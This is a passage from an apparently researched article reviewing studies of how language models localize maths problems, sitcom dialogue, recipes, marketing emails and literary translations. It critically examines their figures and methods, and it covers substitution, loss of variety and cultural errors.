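- *Localized* means that a familiar local item of the same type replaced it. This is substitution, whether or not the choice was a good one.
- *Generalized* means that the model used a broader or vaguer term.
- *Type changed* means that a different type of item took its place.
- *Missing* means that the model left out the item, or part of it.

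In one problem, the tooth fairy leaves Sharon $5.00 for her first lost tooth. Claude's Sicilian version changed Sharon to Carmela and dollars to euros but kept the tooth fairy. It also replaced "$5.00" with "5 euro", which the researchers labelled a change of type because a word had replaced a symbol.

Neither of the two annotators knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian. One speaks Urdu and Sindhi natively and also knows Hindi and Punjabi, and the other speaks Hindi natively and also knows Punjabi and Urdu. GPT-4.1 suggested which words in each translation matched each English item, and the researchers corrected its matches by hand. Google Translate then turned the results back into English. For ambiguous cases, the researchers asked colleagues who knew the language or region.

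The two annotators' chance-corrected agreement on a sample of 966 outcomes was 0.86 out of 1. It was highest for Bengali, at 0.91, though neither could read the language. The labels evidently cover things a person can judge from a back-translation, such as whether a name changed. Suchdev and Lovato did not try to judge whether the new name suited the pupils.

### What the models replaced

The models treated some kinds of item very consistently. The table shows how often they kept an item or replaced it with a local one. The other three labels cover the remaining outcomes.

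| Kind of item | Outcomes | Kept | Replaced with a local item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 42 | 0% | 100% |
| Personal names | 1,176 | 4% | 96% |
| Currency names | 105 | 0% | 94% |
| Foods | 126 | 8% | 87% |
| Drinks | 105 | 41% | 52% |
| Units of measurement | 336 | 45% | 38% |
| Occupations | 210 | 52% | 30% |
| Baked goods | 189 | 6% | 19% |
| Roles, such as student | 105 | 99% | 1% |
| Meals, such as breakfast | 21 | 100% | 0% |

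A row with 21 outcomes covers a single item in a single problem, so the figure for meals is weak evidence about meals in general. Freitas and Lopes Cardoso note in *A Nightmare on LLMs Street* that the first meal of the day is called *mata-bicho* in Guinea-Bissau and *pequeno-almoço* in Portugal. Portuguese is the language of instruction in both countries, so a schoolbook from Lisbon may need a different word for breakfast when it is used in Guinea-Bissau.

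Suchdev and Lovato score each kind of item by subtracting the share kept from the share replaced. They describe items that score near zero as a contested middle, where the models had no clear preference. That description fits drinks and occupations, but not baked goods, which the models seldom kept or replaced with a local equivalent. In three-quarters of cases, they used a vaguer term, changed the type of item or dropped it. The description also doesn't fit the dollar sign, which scored near zero although the models kept it in fewer than 1% of 651 outcomes.

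Suchdev and Lovato are more critical of what the models left unchanged. Terms such as "third-graders" stayed in every language, although Pakistani pupils are in Class 3, Indian pupils in Standard 3 and Italian pupils in *terza elementare*. They take this as evidence that models adapt the surface details of a culture but not its underlying institutions. The example is a fairly minor failure, since a child in Lahore who reads about third-graders will probably understand. Some of the annotators' labels may also be wrong, because Google Translate could easily turn *terza elementare* into "third grade" and hide the correct local term from annotators who don't read Italian.

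Singh and colleagues found a similar preference for substitution in 2024, when they asked three of Meta's Llama models to adapt 1,110 dialogues from *Friends* for India. The scripts contained 3,192 culture-specific items that their annotators considered at least somewhat foreign to Indians. Llama 2 changed 45% of them, and the two versions of Llama 3 changed about 80%. Most of these changes were substitutions, such as replacing the burger chain Wendy's with the Indian chain Haldiram's. The models hardly ever added an explanation, the method professional translators of Chinese menus use most.

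The instructions in the *Friends* study encouraged this. Their two worked examples changed a Beatles concert to one by the Indian singer Shreya Ghoshal, Thanksgiving to Diwali and gelato to kulfi. The instructions also forbade extra lines, and sitcom dialogue has little room for explanations anyway. Suchdev and Lovato gave their models no examples and no such restriction, but the models still replaced nearly all the names and most of the foods.

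### Different models, different names

All three models treated an item the same way in 62.5% of the 2,163 combinations of item and language, but they also used the same wording in only 33.5%. For example, three models writing for Italian pupils might all replace the English name Sarah, but one might use Giulia, another Sofia and the third Chiara.

The 33.5% includes items that all three models kept, where they had little opportunity to differ. When all three chose a substitute, they probably agreed less often than the overall figures suggest.

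Claude and GPT-4.1 were the most similar pair. They treated items the same way in 77% of cases and used the same wording in about half. Claude made the most substitutions, GPT-4.1 kept the most items, and Gemini was the most likely to replace an item with something of a different type. A teacher who switches models will get different names and foods, and may also get more or fewer changes.

Suchdev and Lovato point out that disagreement is not in itself an error. Giulia, Sofia and Chiara, for example, are all ordinary Italian names. Some of the disagreement may also be random. The researchers used a setting that makes a model's output vary from one run to the next, and each model adapted each problem only once per language. If Claude had adapted the same problem twice, the two versions might have differed. Without repeat runs, it is hard to know how much of the disagreement comes from the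 choice of model.

### Eggs at Eid

One of the English problems involves an Easter egg hunt. In the Urdu and Sindhi versions, models turned it into an "egg search competition on Eid". They replaced Easter with Eid, the name of the two main Muslim festivals, but kept the egg hunt, which is not part of either.

A better version would have required a new story. Children in Pakistan commonly receive gifts of money at Eid, so the pupils could have counted coins. The failure is in the rewriting step, as it is when a model changes Thanksgiving to Diwali but keeps the frozen turkey.

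Singh and colleagues collected similar failures. In one scene, a man trails off while talking about the woman who left him, and Monica asks whether he wants to "spell it out with noodles". Two of the three Llama models replaced the noodles with naan, a flatbread, and the third used gulab jamun, a round sweet in syrup. Both are plausible Indian counterparts to a foreign food, but the joke depends on the shape of the noodles, and neither replacement could be used to spell anything.

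In the same scene, the man suggests breaking something valuable that belongs to the woman, and Monica proposes her leg. Llama 2 changed "leg" to "bindi", the decorative dot that many Indian women wear on the forehead. A bindi can't break. The mistake came at the detection step, since "leg" was already clear to every reader and needed no adapting.

Some of the substitutions that Singh and colleagues present as ordinary examples also lose part of the joke. Chandler says he would rather be Mr. Peanut than Mr. Salty, two American snack mascots, and Joey objects that Mr. Salty is a sailor and therefore tough. Llama 3 replaced the mascots with Haldiram's and Bikano, two Indian snack companies, and had Joey call Bikano "a strong brand". In another scene, Joey explains that the only candles in the flat belonged to Chandler's old roommate, who was Jewish, and wishes everyone a happy Chanukah. In the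 adapted version, the roommate is Hindu, the candles are diyas (oil lamps) and the festival is Diwali. These new details are consistent with one another, but the joke relied on the friends having to borrow a minority's festival, and most people in India are Hindu.

Other substitutions work well. "Dehydrated Japanese noodles under fluorescent lights" became "Maggi under the streetlights". Maggi is a brand of instant noodles that millions of Indians grew up with. The new line still describes a cheap meal in mock-romantic terms.

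The researchers had another language model, Mixtral, score each adapted dialogue from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better in the first three columns but worse for stereotyping.

| Model | Localization | Naturalness | Content preserved | Stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 3.53 | 4.32 | 4.56 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 4.36 | 3.97 | 4.03 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 4.44 | 4.05 | 4.27 | 1.37 |

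Llama 2 changed the least and scored best on everything except localization, much as GPT-4o's more literal wine reviews scored higher for faithfulness. But the larger Llama 3 did better than the smaller one on every measure, so a more capable model can make a script more Indian with less loss on the other measures. The smaller Llama 3 made more than twice as many edits as the larger one but changed about the same share of foreign items. In one dialogue it renamed Monica as Nalini, despite a prompt to keep the characters' names. It also changed the meaning of a line by replacing "You had sex, didn't you?" with "You got married, didn't you?"

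Mixtral also judged more than 99% of individual edits to be correct, which is hard to reconcile with these examples. Singh and colleagues compared Mixtral's scores for whole dialogues with those of human raters, using 100 of Llama 2's adaptations. The scores correlated fairly well for naturalness (0.63) and less well for preservation of content (0.39). The researchers did not report a similar check on Mixtral's judgements of individual edits.

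### Taka and rupees

Bengali is the main language of both Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. The maths prompt specified India, where the currency is the rupee, but Suchdev and Lovato report that the models used the Bangladeshi taka in 77 of 101 Bengali cases, while the Hindi versions always used rupees. One Bengali version also replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh. The researchers conclude that models sometimes rely on associations with Bangladesh even when the prompt specifies India.

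The 76.2% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Bengali speakers in India also call the rupee *taka*, and Indian banknotes use that word in their Bengali text. A pupil in Kolkata would see nothing foreign in a sweet that costs ten taka. She would notice the Bangladeshi currency sign, ৳, but Suchdev and Lovato don't report how many of the 77 cases used the sign rather than the word. Neither annotator knew Bengali, so they may not have realized that *taka* can mean either currency.

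The anthem is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. Rabindranath Tagore, a poet from Kolkata, wrote the song in 1905, long before Bangladesh existed, and people in West Bengal know it too.

A reader's language is a poor guide to their country. Freitas and Lopes Cardoso argue this about Portugal and Brazil, which share a language but differ in their norms and ways of communicating. Any bias models show between Bengali-speaking regions may not always favour Bangladesh, since some models favoured West Bengal in tests with the benchmark XCR-Bench.

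### Measuring the loss of variety

A replacement can be perfectly appropriate in one problem and still become a nuisance when it turns up in twenty. To measure this, Suchdev and Lovato used Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how varied a set of values is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the set with value i, and entropy is measured in bits. Entropy is 0 when every value is the same. It rises as the set includes more distinct values and as their shares become more equal.

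Suppose eight English problems each use a different name. Each name has a share of 1/8, and log₂(1/8) is −3, so the entropy is 8 × (1/8 × 3), or 3 bits. A model then adapts the problems for pupils in Delhi, using Priya four times, Rahul twice, and Anita and Rohan once each. The entropy falls to (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3), or 1.75 bits.

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common names that would be just as varied, so each lost bit halves this number. It is 2³, or 8, for the English set and 2^1.75, or about 3.4, for the adapted set. The adapted set contains four different names, but its figure is below four because Priya accounts for half of the set.

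Personal names lost an average of 2.64 bits. Since 2^2.64 is about 6.2, the variety of names shrank roughly sixfold. Each model handled 56 personal-name entries in each language. If all 56 had been different in English, the names in the adapted problems would have been about as varied as nine equally common names.

The researchers also averaged the change in variety across 26 categories of item for each pair of language and model. Variety fell in all 21 pairs, by between 0.06 bits for Gemini in Sicilian and 0.30 bits for Gemini in Hindi. Statistical uncertainty could account for the whole loss only in Gemini's Italian and Sicilian versions. The average loss was largest in Urdu and Sindhi.

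These averages are much smaller than the figure for names. The overall mean of 0.21 bits equals a loss of about 13% of the variety in a typical category, and personal names account for roughly half of it. Many categories hardly changed, though some had too few items to reveal a loss.

Some of the lost variety is not cultural. In Urdu and Sindhi, the variety of currency terms fell by about 0.9 bits, but pupils in Karachi don't need equivalents of dollars, cents and dollar signs if "rupees" will do for all of them. The category that includes weddings and university admissions lost 0.59 bits, but the models kept 93% of those items, so substitution can hardly explain the loss. Perhaps pairs of English words, such as "wedding" and "marriage", became the same word in translation.

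The sixfold loss among names is too large to dismiss in this way. It probably happens because people send each problem to the model as a separate request. The model has no record of the names it chose before, so it can pick the same highly probable name each time. A teacher adapting a whole worksheet would notice if Priya appeared four times. But teachers have favourite names too, and Suchdev and Lovato did not compare the models with human adapters.

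### Recipes

*Cultural Adaptation of Recipes*, a 2024 paper by Yong Cao and colleagues, studies how to adapt recipes between Chinese and English. The task involves translating the recipe and changing its ingredients, cooking methods and layout. Models often changed an ingredient without adjusting the cooking steps to suit it, a mistake similar to changing Easter to Eid but keeping the egg hunt.

In *Bridging Cultures in the Kitchen*, Hu, Maistro and Hershcovich proposed searching for a real recipe from the target culture instead of generating one. A real recipe should at least work, but the closest match is often a rather different dish.

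The next step was to retrieve real recipes for a model to use as references. *Culinary Crossroads* (Hu, Morales-Garzón and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having small open models adapt 500 recipes from seven Latin American countries for cooks in Spain. The original and adapted recipes were both in Spanish, so the models had to change the food rather than translate the text. For example, a Spanish cook could replace nopal, an edible cactus common in Mexican cooking, with any of several vegetables. The researchers generated five versions of each recipe to see how much they varied.

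Retrieval made the five versions more alike. Llama's score for variety of meaning fell from 0.23 without retrieved recipes to about 0.16 with them, although the ingredient lists became somewhat more varied. Even when the researchers retrieved a diverse set of five Spanish recipes, the model relied mainly on the same one or two of them across its five versions in about 76% of cases. The results also scored as less Spanish on a program that predicts a recipe's country from its title and ingredients, and stayed closer to the Latin American originals.

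Hu and colleagues got more varied recipes by giving the model a different retrieved recipe each time, showing it its earlier versions and telling it not to repeat them. The score for variety of meaning rose to 0.27, and the recipes also looked slightly more Spanish than those Llama wrote without retrieval. No human judges rated the quality of the food.

That method addresses repetition among versions of one recipe. Across the whole collection, every approach the team examined reduced the variety of ingredients. Some reduction is natural when recipes from seven cuisines are all adapted to one, and it occurred even when the team only retrieved real Spanish recipes. But the models reduced variety further because they relied more heavily on common ingredients. This is stronger evidence of a fault in the models than the maths study could provide, because the team could compare the models' output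 with real recipes.

Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026), in *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, compared models with human cooks more directly. They had eight open models write national versions of 500 dishes, and compared the roughly 1.3 million usable recipes with human recipes for the same combinations of dish and country. In the title's example, people who made Jamaican versions of Moroccan couscous combined ingredients from both cuisines, while the model used mostly Jamaican ingredients and kept little that was Moroccan.

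Human adapters kept nearly all of a dish's core ingredients, so their versions still resembled the cooking of its country of origin. The models' versions moved closer to the target country's cooking and lost many of those ingredients. They also converged on onion, garlic, salt, pepper, oil, sugar and flour, whatever the cuisine, so a Moroccan dish adapted for Jamaica can lose its Moroccan character without becoming distinctively Jamaican.

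The human recipes differed more from the originals when the two countries were further apart in values, language, religion or geography. The models' recipes showed the same pattern in counts of new and missing words. But on the two measures that tracked cultural distance best in the human recipes, the relationship in the models' recipes was negligible or reversed. Asking the models for a "traditional" or "creative" recipe made little consistent difference.

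The models also confused neighbouring cuisines. Even when the prompt named the target country, 15% to 40% of the countries in the recipe titles were wrong. Typical errors were naming China instead of Taiwan or Japan, and Morocco instead of Tunisia.

Two features of the study probably exaggerate the difference between the models and people. *Crossing Boundaries* (2025), which introduced the human dataset, explains that its recipes come from a large English-language collection and that the researchers selected those with a country in the title. The person who wrote a recipe for "Jamaican couscous" may not be Jamaican, so the human versions show what English-speaking home cooks do with foreign dishes. Carichon and colleagues also heavily penalized repeated words when they ran the models. This would discourage the models from mentioning ingredients again in the instructions, as a recipe must.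 The penalty may partly explain why the models often failed to use the ingredients they had listed, and why their vocabulary seemed so novel.

### Letting people choose the names

If a model keeps choosing the same names, a developer can have people choose them instead. *Bridging the Culture Gap* (Azime, Belay and colleagues, 2025) did this for maths problems in 18 African languages. Volunteers compiled lists of local names, organizations and currencies for each language. They chose unisex names so that a replacement wouldn't clash with a "he" or "she" later in the problem.

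In one example, Mandy owes Benedict $100. A model picks out the names and the currency, and the software looks up replacements in the Swahili list. Mandy becomes Camari, Benedict becomes Julani and dollars become shillings. The software inserts these into the English problem, and the model translates the result, using the original problem and its existing Swahili version as a guide. Automatic checks then test whether the old names are gone, the new ones are present and the text hasn't otherwise changed much. If a check fails, the software returns the ordinary translation.

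Human checkers found that using a list of names worked better than just asking the same model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to localize a problem. When only asked, the model often left the original names in place. The newer models in Suchdev and Lovato's study seldom did, so a list may now be useful mainly for varying the names. The researchers would still need a list long enough to do that and a rule for spreading the names evenly.

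Azime and colleagues left foods and animals unchanged because replacing them tended to produce sentences that made no sense. The naan in the *Friends* study suggests that this was wise. Their method also never changes festivals, which avoids errors such as Eid egg hunts but leaves pupils with an Easter they may not celebrate. Changing the currency can cause problems too. In the new problem, Camari borrows 100 shillings at 2% interest a month. The arithmetic still works, but 100 shillings is less than one US dollar in Kenya or Tanzania, and nobody would charge interest on such a small loan.

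Local details can also affect how well models solve the problems. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was as much as 9% lower on localized versions than on direct translations. Karim and colleagues also found that models scored lower on culturally rewritten problems, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Mistral Saba, by contrast, did better on problems from regions whose data it had trained on.

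The size of this effect depends heavily on how the model is tested. In *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025), a small Llama model solved 74% of the American versions of GSM8K problems but only 49% of the Japanese ones when given no worked examples. With another prompting method, it scored between 70% and 75% on all six cultural versions. A Llama model almost nine times as large scored only 53% on the American problems without examples, so those scores must partly reflect something other than mathematical ability, such as whether the model gave its answer in the expected format.

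## Idioms, politeness and storylines

Models handle puns, idioms and etiquette worse than holidays and foods. A developer can give a model a list of Swahili names to replace Mandy and Benedict, but no such list would help with a pun, a tactful refusal or a story's plot, because their cultural content isn't contained in a single noun. Some failures are obvious to any native speaker, while others appear only when someone compares thousands of texts.

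### "Will you brie mine?"

In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate five English marketing emails for 15 pairs of language and place, such as Spanish for Mexico and Swahili for Kenya. They used a simple form of cultural prompting, telling each model to translate the email for use in a given language in a given country. Five native speakers living in each place then rated its translations as if the emails had arrived in their own inboxes.

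The ratings run from 0 to 3. A 0 means serious failures that would leave a customer confused, offended or annoyed with the company. A 1 means obvious errors that don't hide what the company is selling. A 2 means slightly awkward wording that the company could use without embarrassment, and a 3 means nearly natural local writing. These are the averages for whole emails:

| Model | Overall quality | Content | Style | Suits the audience |
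|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.10 | 2.23 | 2.23 | 2.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.97 | 2.10 | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 2.04 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.72 | 1.77 | 1.98 | 2.05 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 1.60 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.94 |
| Llama 4 | 1.47 | 1.59 | 1.72 | 1.81 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 1.09 | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.55 |

Every model scored lower for overall quality than for content, style or audience, possibly because one bad line can spoil an advertisement, especially if it is the subject line. Aya, a small model from Cohere, scored close to zero in Urdu, Swahili and Afrikaans, which probably reflects a poor command of those languages more than cultural mistakes.

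The raters also scored 25 individual phrases. Holidays averaged 2.20 and a mixed group of "cultural concepts", such as "Zoom call", averaged 2.19. Idioms averaged 1.65 and puns 1.45. Scores varied more by type of phrase than by model or language.

"Will you brie mine?" is the subject line of a Valentine's Day email from a New York cheese shop. The pun works because "brie" sounds enough like "be" to recall "Will you be mine?", a traditional message on Valentine's cards. The models frequently translated it as "be my cheese", which is grammatical and still mentions cheese but loses the pun and would confuse customers.

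None of the five choices for a culture-specific item is easy here. Keeping "brie" fails because the word resembles "be" only in English. An explanation would make the subject line clumsy. Generalizing to "A Valentine's gift for cheese lovers" is safe but dull. Substitution requires a new joke. A copywriter in Mexico might try "Te queso mucho", which replaces *quiero* with *queso* (cheese) in the Spanish for "I love you very much". To find that line, she would have to look for a pun that links cheese and affection rather than a local equivalent of brie, and some languages may not have such a pun.

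Another email, from an American mug company, calls its new range "the cat's pajamas", old slang for something excellent, and then adds "wait no – it's the cat's Mugs". Replacing the idiom with a local one for "excellent" would keep the meaning of the first phrase, but the correction would no longer make sense unless the local idiom also mentioned cats. The models in the *Friends* study made the same kind of mistake when they replaced the noodles with naan.

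Models left idioms in English more often than any other type of phrase. Slator's *Cultural Localization Remains a Weak Spot for AI Translation, Appen Says*, a trade-press report, suggests that they may do this to avoid a wrong adaptation. Keeping the English could be sensible for an American novelty brand, and Van Doren and colleagues plan to study when it works. Their averages exclude phrases left in English, but their statistical model seems to count them as a grade below 0, which would make idioms look worse in the significance tests than in the averages.

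The comparison between types of phrase includes only four idioms, four puns and four holidays. One of the holidays is the discount code NYE2026, which any good translator would leave unchanged, and the cultural concepts include "Happy Birthday", which is easy to translate. Puns and idioms would probably still score lowest if the other phrases were harder, but perhaps by a smaller margin.

A model can also score well on a holiday's name and still adapt the text badly. In one email, a swimwear company announces that Labor Day has arrived and tells customers to pack a beach bag. In the United States, Labor Day falls in early September, at the end of summer. Mexico, Brazil and South Africa hold their equivalent on 1 May, which is autumn in much of Brazil and all of South Africa. If the model translated the name correctly but kept the rest of the message, the email would tell South African customers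 to pack for the beach in autumn.

Raters agreed less about puns than about other phrases, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.31 out of 1, compared with 0.45 overall. They had no professional translations to rate alongside the models', so it is unclear how much of the low score for puns is due to the models rather than the difficulty of translating puns.

All five authors list an affiliation with Appen, a company that sells training data and evaluation services, and they recruited the raters through Appen's platform. The company stands to gain from the conclusion that models need better cultural data and more human evaluation. The researchers published the translations and ratings, so others can check their analysis.

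### A polite email to a Japanese supervisor

Customers who read "be my cheese" will probably suspect a bad translation, but if a translated email sounds rude, the reader may blame the sender. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) studies this risk with five emails from an American employee to a Japanese supervisor. The employee asks for a deadline extension, declines an out-of-hours event, disputes a timeline, apologizes for sending incorrect data, and says thank you for an approved proposal.

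OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese with three different prompts:

- The plain prompt asked only for a translation.
- The audience prompt gave the model the role of a translator who knows Japanese business etiquette. It explained that a subordinate was writing to a supervisor and asked for a polite, respectful tone.
- The instructional prompt added rules, such as using the supervisor's surname and job title, opening and closing with stock phrases, showing humility, and avoiding direct refusals.

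A Japanese research assistant then marked up the translations for formality, directness and mitigation, using a scheme from the linguists Juliane House and Dániel Kádár. Formality covered how the writer addressed the supervisor and signed off. Directness covered how bluntly the writer stated the point and whom the sentence presented as acting. Mitigation covered hedges, apologies and other ways to soften a message, as well as words that intensify regret or thanks.

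The table shows how often some of these features appear across all five emails. The row for softening phrases is the total for nine types that the researchers counted separately.

| Feature | English original | Plain prompt | Audience prompt | Instructional prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Sender presented as acting ("I") | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
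| Softening phrases | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 |
| Self-deprecation (included above) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Intensifiers | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 addressed the supervisor by first name plus a respectful suffix such as *-san*. With the audience prompt, it switched to surnames. Some first names returned with the instructional prompt, because that prompt mentioned that Japanese subordinates often sign with their full name. Under every prompt, the model dropped "I", as Japanese writers normally do.

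Tenzer and colleagues expected the emails to become less direct with each prompt, but directness hardly changed. Each set of emails had only four to six statements to grade, so they could easily have missed a modest shift. Still, the instructional prompt told the model that Japanese communication is often indirect. A model can change a first name to a surname without altering the rest of the email, but it has to restructure the message to make a refusal indirect, a skill Hall would have placed near the bottom of his iceberg.

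Some of the improvement is also circular. The instructional prompt asked for surnames, job titles and humility, and the coding scheme then counted them.

As an independent check, 50 native Japanese speakers rated all 15 translations without seeing the English. They imagined themselves as the supervisor and scored each email from 1 to 7. Appropriateness averaged 5.52 with the plain prompt, 5.72 with the audience prompt and 5.83 with the instructional one. Willingness to do what the email asked averaged 5.41, 5.55 and 5.64 respectively. Both longer prompts scored higher than the plain one on appropriateness, but the difference between the two could be chance. Only the instructional prompt raised willingness by a statistically clear margin.

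These gains are small considering how much the wording changed. Even emails that called the boss by first name averaged 5.5 out of 7. Every version contained some honorific verb forms, which may have been polite enough for many readers. The participants gave nearly the same answers to separate questions about politeness, directness and formality, so the scores can't show whether the unchanged directness bothered anyone.

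The added politeness can also change what the sender says. In the English request for an extension, the report is late because a colleague's dashboard is out of date. The sender apologizes for any inconvenience but doesn't admit neglecting anything. The instructional version adds 私の確認不足, "my failure to check properly". A Japanese supervisor may read this as ordinary humility or may take it literally. An employee who can't read Japanese wouldn't know that she has accepted the blame. The wine reviews had a similar conflict, where more familiar flavours made a translation less faithful.

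Errors in the opposite direction could be even harder to spot. Tenzer et al. describe a Japanese employee who answers 可能です, "It is possible", when an American colleague asks whether a report will be ready by five. The answer may signal doubt, but in literal English it sounds like a yes. Because the translation is accurate and fluent, the American may not notice the problem until the deadline.

### Speak of Cao Cao

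A literary translator has to preserve an author's images as well as the meaning and tone. In *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,470 sentences containing culture-specific items, chosen from novels such as *Don Quixote*, *Anna Karenina* and *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. It covers 12 translation directions among Chinese, English, Japanese, Russian and Spanish.

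GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored each translation from 1 to 7 for accuracy in context, cultural adaptation, communicative effect, fidelity and naturalness. Its rankings agreed moderately with human judgements, about as well as two human annotators agreed with each other. This comparison makes the model look slightly better than it is, because the researchers left out cases where the two annotators were far apart.

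xAI's Grok-4.1 had the highest average score, 5.18. GPT-4 scored 5.14, DeepSeek-V3.2 5.08 and Google Translate 4.50. Across the systems, accuracy in context was highest for geographical and ecological terms (5.03) and lowest for "language symbols" (4.39), which are abstract expressions whose meaning a translator can't work out from their parts. Material culture scored 4.64 and social customs 4.58.

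When someone turns up while others are talking about him, a Chinese speaker may say 说曹操，曹操到 ("speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives"), referring to a warlord at the end of the Han dynasty. Yuan and colleagues give "speak of the devil" as a better English translation than a word-for-word version. That is sound advice for casual dialogue, but in a historical novel a translator might prefer to keep the warlord and rely on the scene to explain him. The scoring guide favours established equivalents because a widely accepted translation can earn full marks.

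Yuan and colleagues also tried two instructions, one asking for a translation that preserves the author's meaning and the other for one that reads naturally and suits the target culture. Without either instruction, most models' translations were closer to the meaning-preserving versions. When GPT-4o received the second instruction, its naturalness score rose by 0.33 and its fidelity score fell by 0.16. Its cultural adaptation score rose by only 0.02, so the instruction mostly made the sentences smoother.

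The scores may overstate how well models would translate a new novel. Many of these books are classics with well-known published translations, which may have been in the models' training data. The benchmark tests sentences one at a time, so it also can't show whether a model translates a form of address consistently from one page to the next.

### *Dream of the Red Chamber* in Japanese

Wang and Di (2026), in *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, compared eight language models with Ito Sohei, a distinguished human translator. The models, from 2025 or slightly earlier, translated into Japanese 500 short passages from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel about a wealthy family in decline. Ito worked on his Japanese translation for nearly fifty years and revised it four times.

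Sixteen evaluators scored the anonymized translations. Eight were Chinese and eight Japanese, and each group contained four graduate students and four professors. Ito averaged 4.27, the models averaged 3.64, and the best of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 3.89. The passages divide equally into five kinds of cultural content:

| Cultural content | Ito's translation | Average of the models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
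| Objects, such as food and clothing | 4.39 | 3.87 | 0.52 |
| Nature | 4.33 | 3.82 | 0.51 |
| Religion and myth | 4.23 | 3.64 | 0.59 |
| Idioms, proverbs and riddles | 4.17 | 3.47 | 0.70 |
| Social customs and etiquette | 4.23 | 3.40 | 0.83 |

Ito's scores hardly vary, while the models' scores fall by almost half a point from objects to etiquette. Idioms and etiquette are therefore particularly difficult for models, not just difficult for everyone. Wang and Di attribute the difficulty with etiquette to honorifics and other expressions that depend on subtle relationships between characters. Ito could learn who outranks whom from the whole novel, whereas a typical test passage is about a sentence long.

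The paper describes three challenges, but only the first, the gap between the models and Ito, concerns the translations themselves. The second is that human judges disagree. Students rated Ito's version 3.70 for readability, while professors rated it 4.52. In interviews, students favored easy, modern wording, and professors wanted language that suited an old novel. Students also found some of the models more readable than Ito. Chinese judges tended to care more about faithfulness to Chinese culture, and Japanese judges about what suits Japanese readers. The scores therefore depend partly on whether a judge prefers moving the reader or moving the writer, in Schleiermacher's terms, and the average doesn't show which preference a translation satisfied.

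The third challenge is automatic scoring. BLEU's ranking of the eight models was almost unrelated to the human ranking. A newer metric and two language models used as judges ranked the models somewhat better, but none of the four reliably distinguished a good translation of a particular passage from a bad one. This is a reason for caution about GPT-5-nano's scores in the other novel benchmark.

Wang and Di found that models clearly preferred domesticating translations and often lost Chinese imagery in the process. This can be consistent with the finding that models naturally stay close to the author's meaning, because a translation can keep the meaning and lose the image. For example, 布衣 literally refers to clothes of coarse cloth, which commoners wore, and means a commoner. Translating it as "commoner" keeps the meaning but loses the reference to cloth, so one researcher might call the translation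 faithful and another might call it domesticating.

A Japanese reader who doesn't have the Chinese text won't notice that the cloth is missing. She may well notice that a servant speaks too casually to his mistress, but she can't tell whether the author or the translator is responsible.

### What remains when the names are gone

A bilingual critic can find an image lost in translation by checking the original, but a new story written by a model has no original. A parent who reads one such story to a child may find nothing wrong with it. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues, 2026) examines a problem that appears only across many stories, just as the loss of variety in names appeared only across many maths problems.

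Researchers asked five models to write English stories for children of 193 nationalities on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption. Each model wrote five stories for each combination of topic and nationality, or 120,625 stories. The models were free to change the plot as well as the names, so the stories show what a model alters when only the nationality changes. This isn't strictly adaptation, since the models had no source text.

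Bhatt and colleagues distinguish two ways to make a story local. In templated localization, the plot stays the same and the details differ. In one version, Mark buys a sandwich in Chicago after baseball practice; in the other, Biren buys a samosa in Bangalore after cricket practice. Both return the extra change they received. In holistic localization, the events differ too. Biren might be a driver in Mumbai who turns back through the traffic to return a passenger's bag.

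To find out which kind the models produced, the researchers tested what was left after they hid the cultural markers, the words most closely associated with each nationality:

1. They scored every word by how strongly it was associated with each nationality's stories. "Cricket" would score high for India and low for Iceland.
2. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to guess the nationality from the story. On GPT-4o mini's stories, it scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing at random would score about 0.005.
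3. They masked the most strongly associated words, a few more at a time, until the classifier did no better than guessing. For GPT-4o mini, this took 11% of the vocabulary. The figure ranged from 9% to 17% across the five models.
4. They measured how much of the remaining text the stories shared, using the Jaccard similarity of their four-word sequences.

Masking the same number of words at random, as a control, reduced the classifier's performance more slowly than masking the cultural markers did. Random masking also halved the overlap between GPT-4o mini's stories for different nationalities, from 0.016 to 0.008, whereas masking the markers raised it to 0.021. Masking normally breaks up phrases that two stories share, but masking the markers revealed shared phrases that different names and foods had interrupted.

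One of these phrases, "There lived a young boy named" followed by a masked name, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities. Another, "became a role model", appeared in stories for 192. Children in 58 sets "loved to play" a masked sport, which was baseball for Americans, cricket for Indians and hockey for Canadians.

This is good evidence of stock wording but weaker evidence of identical plots, since two stories can share phrases and have different plots, or tell the same plot in different words. An overlap of 0.021 means that two stories shared only about 2% of their four-word sequences, even after masking. It is more useful to compare this overlap with that between stories for the same nationality. Stories for different nationalities overlapped 74% as much as stories for the same one before masking, and 83% as much after it, so nationality makes little difference to the wording once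 the markers are gone.

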